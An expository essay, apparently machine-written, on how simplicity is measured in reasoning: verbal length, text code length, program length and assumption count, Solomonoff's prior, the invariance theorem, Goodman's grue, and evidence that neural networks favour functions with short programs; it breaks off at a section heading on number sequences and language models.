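# Verbal Simplicity and Program Length in Language-Model Reasoning

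## What does it mean for a hypothesis to be simple?

Occam's razor is the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. It is named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century philosopher, though the statistician Cosma Shalizi notes in the notebook entry *Occam's Razor* (2016) that Ockham did not state it in any of its common modern senses. Ockham's own rule was that one should not multiply entities beyond necessity. Neither version includes a way to measure simplicity, so anyone applying the razor has to decide what to count, and that choice can change which explanation is simplest.

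Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, took up the problem in a 2007 essay also called *Occam's Razor*. He starts with a retort he credits to the science-fiction author Robert Heinlein, who offered this as the simplest explanation of all: "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." The sentence is short and no fact contradicts it, but it explains nothing. His other example is lightning. The Norse attributed it to Thor, a powerful agent who was angry, which anyone can understand. Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, take much longer to explain to a person, who has to learn calculus first. Yudkowsky holds that the equations are still the simpler hypothesis, because a program that simulates them is far easier to write than one that simulates an angry mind.

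The difference between a hypothesis's length in words and its length as a program matters for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn mostly from text, where a witch takes one word to name. If a language model is biased toward simple hypotheses, that bias might depend on the length of the sentence, the length of the program, or something else.

### Priors, likelihoods and language models

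A hypothesis is a candidate rule or explanation for some data. In the Bayesian account of reasoning, a reasoner should believe each hypothesis in proportion to the product of its prior and its likelihood. The prior is the probability the reasoner gives the hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true.

A coin example from Yudkowsky's essay shows why likelihood alone is not enough to judge a hypothesis. Suppose six flips come up HTTHHT. A fair coin produces that sequence with probability 1/64. The hypothesis that somebody fixed the coin to show HTTHHT gives the sequence probability 1, so it fits 64 times better. But some fixed-coin hypothesis would fit any six flips equally well, so a reasoner who looked only at fit would end up believing that all fair coins are fixed. The remedy is to give more detailed hypotheses lower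 priors. Specifying six flips takes six bits, and if each bit halves the prior, the prior falls by a factor of 64, which exactly cancels the gain in fit.

Two hypotheses often fit the same data equally well. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a string of ten zeros, which fits both "zeros forever" and "ten zeros, then ones". A learner that expects another zero has an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. An inductive bias towards hypotheses that are simple by some stated measure is called a simplicity bias.

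A language model is a program that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To get the probability of a sentence, we multiply the probabilities the model gives to each of the sentence's tokens in turn.

### Four measures of simplicity

Verbal length is the number of words or tokens in a natural-language statement of the hypothesis. Heinlein's witch hypothesis is very simple by this measure.

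Text code length is also computed from the statement, but it measures how predictable the statement is. An efficient code gives short codewords to common messages and long ones to rare messages, so a message's length in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. If a language model gives a sentence probability 1/2, its text code length is one bit; at probability 1/1,024, it is ten bits. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) uses the same quantity to grade language models by how well they compress documents. Text code length can disagree with word count. Yudkowsky abbreviates Heinlein's sentence to the single word "Tldtsiawsdi!", but a model that had never encountered this word would give almost every piece of it a low probability, so the word could take more bits than a common ten-word sentence.

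Program length is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that computes the hypothesis or its data. It does not depend on how the hypothesis is worded. For data, it is usually called Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares sequences of 10,000 bits. One repeats 0001, and a one-line program can produce it by printing "0001" 2,500 times. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin, and its shortest program will almost certainly be about as long as the sequence, because the program can do little more than quote it. The exact length depends on the programming language.

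The fourth measure, assumption count, is the number of separate causes, entities or axioms that an explanation needs, and it is the closest to Ockham's own rule. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, built a version of it to grade language models on puzzles about invented families of creatures. A model has to supply missing facts that explain a list of observations, and it scores well if it supplies few facts and uses each one often in the proofs. In one of their illustrations, the best answer has three hypotheses, each used three times in the proofs of the observations. A rival answer also explains everything, but its five hypotheses are used ten times in total, an average of two, so it scores two divided by three, or 0.67. A plain count does not measure how much each assumption contains, so "she is a witch" and "all rats are mammals" both count as one.

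Suppose somebody finds a sequence of 1,000 binary digits, 010101 and so on to the end, and considers two hypotheses: "A witch did it" and "The digits 0 and 1 alternate". Which hypothesis is simpler depends on which of the four measures we use.

| Measure | What it counts | Simpler hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal length | Words or tokens in the statement | The witch, by four words to six |
| Text code length | Bits, from the probability a language model gives the statement | Depends on the model and on the text before the statement |
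| Program length | Bits in the shortest program | Alternation, by a wide margin |
| Assumption count | Separate causes, entities or axioms | Neither: one witch, one rule |

The second row has no fixed answer because a model's probabilities depend on context. A model assigns the witch sentence a higher probability after the opening of a fairy tale than in the middle of a statistics lecture.

### The Solomonoff prior

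In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a prior. Fix a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and give each program p the weight 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. A program that is one bit longer gets half the weight. The prior probability of a string of data x is then the sum of these weights over every program whose output begins with x:

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

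If the computer were fed random bits from a fair coin, the first |p| flips would spell out p with probability 2^(−|p|), so P(x) is roughly the probability that a random program prints x. (The sum is at most one because the setup lets no complete program be the beginning of another.) Neth points out that the formula assumes a string should have a higher prior if a shorter program produces it, and also if more programs do. The probability of a given next digit is the prior of the string with that digit added, divided by the prior of the string so far. In Neth's example, a two-line Python program prints zeros for ever, while the program for ten zeros and then ones needs a counter and an extra loop. With Python as the language, the prior therefore favours another zero after ten zeros.

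One reason to favour short hypotheses is that there are few of them. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer. A reasoner with a finite amount of belief to spread over infinitely many hypotheses therefore has to give most of the long ones very little. This does not prove that the world is simple, and Shalizi thinks experience flatly contradicts any hope that simpler theories are more likely to be true. He leans towards the philosopher Kevin Kelly's idea that preferring simple theories is a good policy because it leads an inquirer to the truth faster, though he adds that Kelly's proofs still depend on some awkward definitions of "complexity" and "faster".

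Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior. Finding P(x) requires knowing which programs eventually print x, but some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. A short program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may print x on the next step, or never, so there is no general way to know when to stop searching for the shortest program that prints x. One can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−|p|) each time a program p finishes printing x. The running total approaches P(x) from below, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, but there is no general way to tell how far below P(x) it still is.

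Practical versions therefore limit the search. Neth describes a search that stops after a fixed time and keeps the shortest program found. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) instead enumerates every program up to a maximum length in a toy language with five instructions and a halt symbol.

Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, replace Solomonoff's program length with verbal length. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write six English hypotheses for each of a set of small coloured-grid puzzles, then scored each hypothesis by multiplying its accuracy by its brevity in tokens. This also changes how much length counts against a hypothesis. The brevity score falls linearly from 1 for the shortest hypothesis to 0 for the longest, so the longest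 of the six gets no weight even if it predicts every cell correctly. Using verbal length may do little harm in these puzzles, where every hypothesis is about moving or recolouring squares and uses much the same vocabulary. It would do much more harm if a hypothesis could include a word like "witch", which is short in English but would take a long program to specify.

### Complexity that the listener already stores

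Yudkowsky has two arguments against the witch, and they are easy to run together because the same sentence falls to both.

The word "witch" can be short because the listener already has the concept it refers to. Yudkowsky illustrates this by abbreviating Heinlein's sentence to "Tldtsiawsdi!", or better still to "Fnord!". The explanation then fits into one word but is no simpler, since the speaker must first tell the listener what "Fnord" stands for. "Witch" differs only in that the listener learned its meaning long ago. Anger also seems simple to people because they do not see the neural circuitry that produces it. A program cannot rely on a listener's concepts, so anyone writing one to simulate Thor has to specify how his anger works. This is why Thor is so much more complex than Maxwell's equations when measured by program length.

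One reader who commented on *Occam's Razor* thought that Yudkowsky's claim about "an intelligent emotional mind like Thor" depended heavily on the word "emotional". If intelligence has some short mathematical core, the program for an intelligent god might also be short, perhaps shorter than the known laws of physics with their long list of particles. Other readers answered that the program must specify a mind that wants lightning, magnets and light to behave as though Maxwell's equations held. Such a program must include the content of the equations in some form, as well as the mind. The first reader accepted that god-programs are probably longer, but not "enormously" longer. Yudkowsky's ranking of Maxwell's equations as simpler than Thor therefore stands, though how much simpler they are is still a guess.

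Another commenter pointed out that the Norse already knew about people. Any model of their world had to include angry agents, so reusing the concept to explain thunder would add little to the model's length. This objection is about whether to measure description length in English, Norse, or the code of some universal computer.

### A two-part code for the witch

Yudkowsky's other argument is that "a witch did it" does not shorten the description of the data. To see this in numbers one needs a two-part code. Alice wants to send some data to Bob in as few bits as possible. She first sends a hypothesis, and then she sends whatever Bob still needs in order to reconstruct the data with the hypothesis in hand. Grünwald writes the total as

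L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the length of the data given the hypothesis. The minimum description length principle is to choose the hypothesis that makes the total smallest. In the formulation of Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, the first term is a penalty for complexity: a hypothesis that takes more bits to describe has to save at least as many on the data. Grünwald's standard case is a curve through scattered points. A straight line is cheap to state but leaves large errors to send. A curve that wiggles through every point leaves no errors, but its coefficients take many bits. The smallest total usually lies between the two.

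*Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) explains that L(H) is minus the logarithm of the prior and L(D|H) is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, so the hypothesis with the shortest total message is also the most probable. Choosing a code for hypotheses therefore means choosing a prior. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) makes this point about neural networks, where the prior over the weights determines their description length and, through it, the network's inductive bias.

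Now suppose Alice sends the 1,000 alternating digits. With no hypothesis, she lists them, which takes 1,000 bits. She can instead send a short Python program, print('01'*500), which means "repeat 01 five hundred times". The program has 15 characters, which take 120 bits at eight bits each. Bob runs it and gets every digit, so Alice sends 120 bits in total.

Or she can send the sentence "A witch did it." This also has 15 characters, including spaces and the full stop, so it takes 120 bits. But Bob can't work out any of the digits from it, so Alice still has to send all 1,000. That makes 1,120 bits in total, more than if she had sent no explanation. Yudkowsky calls the accusation a "useless prologue". He says the trick is in the word "it", which refers to all the data without describing any of it.

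Both hypotheses take 120 bits to state here, so the difference between the totals of 120 and 1,120 bits comes entirely from L(D|H), which measures fit. Under the witch hypothesis, all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences are equally likely, so the observed one has a likelihood of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Under the program, its likelihood is 1. This argument from fit does not depend on any hidden complexity in the word "witch". Even if Alice could name a witch with a single bit, her total would be 1,001 bits, one more than the bare list.

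(Yudkowsky's own sequence has only ten digits. In this crude code that is too few for any hypothesis to pay its way, because the bare list costs ten bits. A pattern has to go on for a while before it is worth stating.)

A commenter on the essay objected that his model of a witch would produce 01010101 more often than a jumble such as 00011011. If "A witch who likes patterns did it." gives the alternating sequence a probability of about one in a thousand, the data take roughly ten bits to encode. The sentence takes 272, and the total of 282 is well below the length of the bare list, so this witch does explain something. Yudkowsky answered that the message now consists of an accusation, a program and the coded data, and asked why one should not leave out the accusation. Bob also can't turn those ten bits back into digits unless he already has a catalogue of the patterns that witches like, which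 the English sentence did not send him. A program would have to include it. A witch with definite tastes thus escapes the argument from fit, but the information hidden behind the word "witch" must then be counted, so the argument about stored complexity applies in full.

### Three places for a simplicity bias

A language model does several things with a hypothesis, so each of the four measures can apply to more than one of them.

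A language model can learn a function, a rule that takes inputs to outputs, without putting the rule into words. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4 saw labeled strings of bits. In some prompts, two rules fit all the examples: the label copies the first bit, or it matches the majority of three other bits. GPT-4's labels for new strings then followed the first-bit rule. When only the majority rule fit the examples, its labels followed that rule. This evidence comes only from the labels, so it would hold even if GPT-4 could not describe either rule.

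A model also assigns higher probability to some texts than to others. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) notes that these probabilities can differ even between two pieces of source code that compute the same function. A high probability also does not mean that the model treats a sentence as true. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) analyses a sentence's probability as a mixture of how likely its message is and how well formed its wording is.

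Finally, a model can endorse an explanation when a user asks it to choose or to judge. Its answers may not match its probabilities, as research on grammar suggests. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the probability that models gave to a word with their answers when asked which word should come next, and the two did not match. Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models and also warn against treating prompted answers as a readout of what a model has learned about language. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) is more cautious about the failure to find introspection, which rests on null results, but allows that the two methods may draw on different knowledge. None of these experiments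 concerned explanations, but if answers and probabilities differ over whether a verb should be singular, it would be rash to assume that they agree over which explanation is better.

A single model could easily give three different results. It may assign a high probability to "a witch did it" after the opening of a fairy tale. It may continue the sequence 010101... without an error when given the first hundred digits. If a user asks why a coin has alternated between heads and tails a hundred times, it may answer that somebody has rigged the machine that tosses it.

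## Is English a legitimate language for measuring simplicity?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Yudkowsky ranks Maxwell's equations as simpler than Thor, so he needs a reason to think that a different language would not reverse the order. A theorem from the 1960s limits how much languages can disagree about program length, but it allows far more disagreement than it first appears to. This makes English easier to defend as a language for measuring simplicity than Yudkowsky's essay suggests.

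### The invariance theorem

Take two universal programming languages, A and B, each of which can express any program. Anyone who has a program in B can turn it into a program in A by putting an interpreter in front of it. The interpreter is itself a program, written in A, that reads B code and carries it out. Its length is the same whatever B program follows. If K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in A, and K_B(x) the length of the shortest in B, then

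K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where c is the length of the interpreter. An interpreter for A written in B gives the same inequality the other way round. So the two lengths can never differ by more than the longer of the two interpreters, and this limit does not depend on x. This is the invariance theorem. Solomonoff had already indicated it in 1964, according to Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*. Yudkowsky relies on it in *Occam’s Razor* to answer readers who dislike Turing machines, the idealised computers in Solomonoff's scheme. They may use any other universal language, he writes, for a constant penalty the size of an interpreter.

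The constant hardly matters for long data, because a 500-bit interpreter is negligible next to a billion-bit video. As Sterkenburg states the guarantee, the program lengths per digit converge if we fix two machines and then let a sequence grow. If we fix the sequence first and choose the machines afterwards, the difference can be arbitrarily large. For example, someone could make *War and Peace* simple by designing a universal language with a one-symbol command that prints it. The theorem still holds, because an interpreter for that language has to contain the novel.

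The theorem also does not guarantee that two languages will rank hypotheses in the same order. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) gives a small example in which one language has commands for both addition and multiplication, and another has only addition. A program that multiplies is as long as one that adds in the first language, but longer in the second, because the programmer must write out multiplication in terms of addition.

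*Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) describes a larger case from logic. Four yes-or-no features give 16 kinds of thing and 65,536 possible categories, each a different way to divide the kinds into members and non-members. A logical language with nine operators can express every category in at most eight symbols. A language whose only operator is NAND ("not both") needs up to sixteen, and one with only OR and NOT needs up to thirty-five. All three languages can express every category, but which categories count as simple depends on the operators.

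### Bits of prior against bits of evidence

Suppose two hypotheses compete to explain some data, and the interpreters between languages A and B are each 500 bits long.

| Language | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Favoured before any data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 bits | 45 bits | The first, by 15 bits |
| B | 60 bits | 40 bits | The second, by 20 bits |

The first hypothesis's length differs by 30 bits between the languages and the second's by 5, so both rows are consistent with the theorem. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, so a learner that uses A starts out favouring the first hypothesis by about 33,000 to 1, while a learner that uses B favours the second by about a million to 1.

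Evidence is also measured in bits. An observation that is twice as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second provides one bit of evidence for the first. Suppose the first hypothesis is true and each observation provides half a bit on average, which means it is about 1.4 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. The learner that uses B starts 20 bits behind, so it needs 40 observations to reach even odds. After 60 it favours the truth by about a thousand to one, so the wrong language has only delayed it.

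Sterkenburg proves a general limit on this penalty. Here, a predictor's loss on an observation is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A Bayesian learner's probability for a sequence is the sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses give it, each multiplied by that hypothesis's prior weight. The sum can't be smaller than any one of its terms, so if the true hypothesis has weight w, the learner gives the sequence at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis does. The learner's total loss therefore exceeds the true hypothesis's by at most −log₂ w, however long the sequence. For the first hypothesis, this limit is 30 bits in language A and 60 bits in B (ignoring a technical detail about how the weights add up).

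But 20 bits was a mild case. With 500-bit interpreters, the theorem would allow the first hypothesis to take 530 bits in B and the second only a few. The learner would then need more than a thousand observations to catch up. A camera can easily collect that many, but a historian who wants to know why one ship sank can't. When evidence is that scarce, the choice of language alone can determine which hypothesis the learner prefers. And if the two hypotheses agree about everything that anyone will observe, each observation provides zero bits of evidence and the learner never catches up.

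Sterkenburg shows that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing prior weights. The forum post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* similarly calls it confusing that a formal version of Occam's razor has a free parameter. Sterkenburg also doubts that the razor contributes to the reliability of Solomonoff's predictor. The predictor is provably reliable because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very large class, which would remain true if we described the same weights without mentioning program length.

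Getting different lengths in another language is not enough to rule out English, since Python and Turing machines have the same problem. But the theorem applies only to universal languages, and English is not obviously universal.

### English needs an interpreter

The proof of the theorem depends on the interpreter, a definite program that takes a text in one language and produces its output. Python has an interpreter, but English sentences do not determine an output by themselves. "The bank collapsed" could lead a reader to expect a run on deposits or a muddy river. The reader uses context to choose between the two, then works out what else to expect from a great deal of knowledge that is not in the sentence.

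English can also be used to describe its own definitions, which leads to a paradox that Bertrand Russell credited to a librarian named G. G. Berry. The paradox concerns "the smallest positive integer not definable in fewer than twelve words". There are only finitely many phrases of fewer than twelve words, so some positive integers have no definition that short, and one of them is the smallest. But the quoted phrase defines that integer in eleven words. "The length of the shortest English definition" therefore can't be a well-defined number for every integer.

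The same trick causes less trouble in a programming language. Suppose some program could compute the program length of any string. A slightly longer program could then search for the first string whose program length is over a million bits, and print it. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. So no program can compute program length in general, though the program length of each string is still a definite number.

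One way to make English a usable measure of simplicity is to specify who reads it. A 2018 forum post, *Is the human brain a valid choice for the Universal Turing Machine...*, proposes a simulated human in an empty room with an endless notebook. The input is a string of instructions in English, and the output is whatever sensory data the human writes down. The post points out that Heinlein's witch is then one of the shortest hypotheses, because the reader already understands women, streets and witches.

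A commenter replied that this machine is universal, provided the human is long-lived and good at following instructions. The instructions can always say "run the following Python program", so an English description never has to be much longer than a Python one. The argument from fit still applies, because the human needs to be told what the witch did. But the argument about complexity hidden in the word "witch" fails, because the word adds little length on this machine.

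The same commenter had a more serious worry, that a prior is meant to come before the evidence, but an adult brain has already learned from a great deal of it. Suppose a doctor finds "it's the flu" a short explanation because she has seen thousands of flu cases. If she gives the flu a high prior because that explanation is short, and then counts the same cases as evidence for it, she has counted them twice. She can avoid this by counting only later observations as evidence.

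A trained language model could also serve as the reader. Given a hypothesis in English, it assigns a probability to whatever data follow. With fixed weights, the calculation is definite, so "The bank collapsed" gets a single set of predictions, whether or not they are the ones the writer meant. To be strictly universal, the model would also need unlimited memory and the ability to run any program without errors. The double-counting problem is worse here than for the doctor, because the model's training data may describe the experiment whose result it is supposed to predict.

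The constant also becomes enormous. A model with seven billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes 112 billion bits. A better encoding might shorten that considerably, but a guarantee that description lengths in English-for-this-model and Python agree to within some tens of billions of bits doesn't help compare two hypotheses that fit on a postcard. Another commenter on the 2018 post concludes that a machine given short codes for favourite hypotheses will return those hypotheses, and that Solomonoff's theory deserves neither credit nor blame for it.

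Choosing the simplest machine requires a language in which to measure the simplicity of machines. The same commenter suggested starting with an arbitrary machine, finding the machine that is shortest to describe in its language, and repeating the step until the answer stops changing. He then withdrew the idea, because one can build a machine that gives the shortest code to itself. He preferred a standard textbook machine, which looks too small to have a complex concept like "witch" built in, but he knew of no theoretical reason to trust it.

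### What a vocabulary knows

If every language carries a prior, it matters whether the one in English is good. The forum post *Occam’s Razor, Complexity of Verbal Descriptions, and Core Concepts* argues that it often is. If a ship has sunk, "a storm destroyed it" is a short explanation, while "a green scaly sea-dragon with three horns destroyed it" is a long one. English has a word for storms because people often meet them. If sailors met the dragons every week and had never seen a storm, they would have a short word for the dragon, perhaps "blick", and would need a long phrase about rain and wind to describe a storm. English here resembles an efficient code, so preferring short explanations means, to some extent, preferring common causes.

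The philosopher Pruss (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*. Ideally, he thinks, we would measure length in a language whose basic words match the real divisions in nature. But finding those divisions is a large part of what science is for, so we don't yet know them when we need to choose a prior. Some languages are clearly bad, such as one in which only fairies have a short description. Pruss proposes using a language suited to human beings as communicators, which in practice means starting with an ordinary human language.

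Pruss offers two reasons why this might lead to the truth: being human may require some trust in human nature, and a good God who loves truth may have made us. Readers who accept neither can use the storm example instead. People who talk about weather, animals and one another have had many chances to find out which words are useful, so English provides a respectable prior over what sinks ships. This reasoning gives much less support for using English to judge theories of electromagnetism, which people didn't need to discuss until recently.

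People also talk about things they never encounter, and some of these have short names. "Dragon" is a short word, and "a dragon destroyed it" has as many words as "a storm destroyed it". The dragon in the "blick" post looks complicated only because the description adds scales, horns and a colour. One commenter on the post observed that "god did it" is almost unbeatable for brevity and would explain fossils and rainbows equally well.

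### Are minds already paid for?

The previous section mentioned the objection that the Norse already knew about people, so they could reuse the idea of an angry agent with little added complexity. Conditional complexity makes this objection precise. K(h | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces hypothesis h when given background knowledge b as input, not counting the length of b. If b contains most of the information needed to produce h, K(h | b) can be tiny even when K(h) is huge.

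Suppose a program for a human mind takes a billion bits from scratch, but only fifty if it can point to a mind in the background and change a few details. A detective investigating a burglary already knows that the town is full of people, so an explanation that involves one more person needs only about fifty extra bits. People don't reason as if it needed a billion, and they shouldn't, because they would then have to attribute nearly everything to impersonal causes such as the wind.

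On this view Thor's mind also takes little code to specify, and his powers take more. The background contains plenty of angry people, but none who can throw lightning, so a program for Thor has to specify that power. As readers of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, the program still has to include Maxwell's equations in some form. It then needs fifty bits for the mind and some further code to connect his temper to the weather. Thor is therefore still more complex than the equations alone, but the gap has shrunk from a billion bits to fifty plus the length of the connecting code. Yudkowsky ranks the two correctly, though apparently for the wrong reason.

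A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that a burglar and a thunder god play different roles in a theory. In physics, minds are a late consequence of laws that don't refer to minds, so adding a burglar requires no change to the laws. A god who controls electricity would have to be one of the laws, and the fact that minds evolved on Earth is no reason to expect a mind there. I think this answer is right about how surprising such a god would be, but it does not restore the billion-bit penalty. Program length doesn't depend on running time, so a program could simulate ordinary physics until a brain evolved, copy that brain, and start again with the copy controlling the lightning. The program would be absurd, but to specify the brain it would need only the brain's address in the simulation, which is much shorter than a full description of the brain.

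The harder question is how much may go into b. If the background contains the hypothesis itself, K(h | b) is close to zero for any h, and a Norse priest whose background includes the whole of his religion will find Thor very simple indeed. An honest account has to pay for the background too:

K(b) + K(h | b) + L(D | h, b)

The last term is the length of the data given both the background and the hypothesis, as in a two-part code. A concept now belongs in the background if it saves more bits across all the data than its definition takes up. "Person" easily meets this test because it helps explain footprints, meals, quarrels and most of what a villager sees in a day, while "witch" saves no bits on a sequence of coin flips.

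For a language model, though, the data are texts. The concept of a witch helps a great deal in predicting fairy tales, trial records and film reviews, so a model that compresses text well should have a short code for it. Including the concept shortens the encoding of those texts by at least as much as its definition adds. But the code's length reflects how often people write about witches, and a reasoner who used it as a prior for why a coin alternates would be using statistics about writing to answer a question about the world.

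### Green, grue and the learner's own primitives

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a word that shows how much simplicity depends on language. A thing is "grue" if someone first examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are both four words long and fit the evidence equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds first examined in 2030.

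Whether "green" or "grue" takes longer to define depends on which words a language starts with. In English, "grue" needs a long definition with a date in it, such as "green if examined before 2030 and blue otherwise". People who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need an equally long definition for "green", which to them means "grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise".

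The invariance theorem helps little here, even though the interpreter between the two languages is only a couple of definitions long. Until 2030, each new emerald provides zero bits of evidence for choosing between the hypotheses, so a learner who starts out favouring the wrong one will keep favouring it. Goodman's solution was to prefer words with a better record of use in past predictions, which he called entrenchment. This resembles the defence of English based on its vocabulary and has the same weakness, because people can use a bad concept for centuries, as they did when they blamed witches for bad harvests.

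Another reply is that a device for detecting green needs only a light sensor, while a device for detecting grue also needs a calendar. This breaks the symmetry by appealing to the learner's equipment. Endress argues that any useful measure of simplicity for people has to be built from the operations they actually have. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, also holds that simplicity is always contingent and that learning starts from some initial guess.

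Endress gives evidence that the same formal rule can be easy in one setting and very hard in another. Seven-month-old babies notice the repetition in syllables such as "dubaba" and recognise it in new syllables. Adults fail to learn the same kind of pattern when the repeated elements are parts of speech, as in noun-noun-verb, although they can tell nouns from verbs and learn other rules about their order. People also find it easier to see that a figure is symmetrical than that it consists of two copies of a shape, even though symmetry requires the extra operation of mirror reversal.

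Some of these primitives do carry information about the world. Animals readily associate a taste with later sickness and a sound with pain, but have great trouble associating a taste with pain or a sound with sickness. All these associations are equally complex to state, but sickness usually comes from food and pain usually comes from outside, so a learner with this bias has a good prior for the conditions in which its ancestors lived. Endress also cites Ptolemy's astronomy. Greek astronomers calculated with ruler and compass, which made circles easy to use, so his system of circles upon circles was an efficient way for them to compute where a planet would appear, even though it has since become a byword for needless complexity.

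If words come from such primitives, a short word may show only that its meaning is easy for people to learn. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik study this in quantifiers, words such as "some", "all" and "most". Linguists have proposed that the simple quantifiers in every language are monotone. For example, "most" is monotone, so if most people in Seattle like to hike, and hiking is a way of going outdoors, then most of them like to go outdoors. "At least 6 or at most 2" is not monotone, so under this proposal no language has a single word for it. A lack of things to describe probably doesn't explain the missing word, since groups of seven and groups of one are both common.

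In 2019, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik trained neural networks to judge whether a made-up quantifier was true of a situation. The networks learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2". In 2025, Steinert-Threlkeld and Christopher Haberland sampled a wide range of quantifiers and found that the more monotone ones were generally easier to learn. Monotone quantifiers also tend to have shorter logical formulas, so either ease of learning or logical simplicity might explain why languages prefer them. When Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik put both into one regression, ease of learning was a much better predictor of how monotone a quantifier was, and formula length added very little.

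In 2023 van de Pol and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a logical language by estimating program length with a standard compression method. Monotone quantifiers again came out simpler, but quantifiers with other properties that languages seem to share often came out more complex. The results still depended on an arbitrary choice, because the researchers had to encode each quantifier as a string of bits, and different encodings could rank the quantifiers differently.

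Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik conjecture that ease of learning is the more stable measure, and that sufficiently general learners will agree on which meanings are easy, much as universal languages agree on program length up to a constant. They concede that this is false without some restriction to natural meanings, because no learner is best at everything. Their evidence so far is that LSTMs and transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) rank quantifiers in much the same order, despite being quite different. That is encouraging for quantifiers, but "witch" is a different sort of word, and the ease with which people learn it is not evidence that witches exist.

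## Do neural networks favour patterns with short programs?

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. Training changes the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Modern networks often have many more weights than examples, so they could fit the examples in a vast number of ways, most of which would give useless answers on new inputs. Yet trained networks tend to do well on new inputs. One proposed explanation is that they have a simplicity bias much like Solomonoff's prior, which favours functions with short programs.

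### Small networks and yes-or-no functions

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this explanation on functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 binary digits describes each function completely, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the combinations until the networks made no mistakes on them, then tested the networks on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit all 64 training examples, and a learner that picked one of these at random would, on average, get half of the test answers right.

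A measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the method behind zip files, scored each function's complexity from its 128-digit string. It scans the string from left to right for stretches that have already occurred, so a repetitive string scores lower than a string of coin tosses.

They also measured which functions an untrained network computes by giving it random weights, recording the function it computed, and repeating this 100 million times. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity, so each extra bit of complexity roughly halved the probability, as in Solomonoff's prior.

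The rate at which the prior falls with complexity matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Suppose the true function has a complexity of 20 bits. Of the roughly 2¹⁰⁰ functions with a complexity of 100 bits, about 2³⁶ will fit 64 examples by luck. With equal priors, these lucky functions together outweigh the true one by 2³⁶ to one. With a prior of 2^(−K), the true function has a weight of 2⁻²⁰ and the lucky ones have a combined weight of 2⁻⁶⁴, so the true function outweighs them by 2⁴⁴ to one. A weaker bias may not be enough. With a prior of 2^(−K/4), the true function has a weight of 2⁻⁵ and the lucky ones have a combined weight of 2¹¹, so they outweigh it by about 65,000 to one.

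Mingard's group checked this by weakening the bias. In one common type of network, spreading the initial random weights more widely weakens it. With a spread of 8 instead of 1, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but that did not make up for the enormous number of complex ones. Networks with the wider spread typically learned functions more complex than the target, and they made many more mistakes than those with the narrower spread when the target was simple. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

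Mingard and colleagues measured the prior using random weights, whereas training normally uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce errors. When they combined this prior with the likelihood, the result closely predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be. A wider spread of initial weights also increased errors on handwritten digits and small photographs, although these tasks were too large for the full calculation. None of these networks was a language model, and the researchers suggest that much of the success of models like GPT-4 comes from further biases that training introduces.

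### Number sequences and language models

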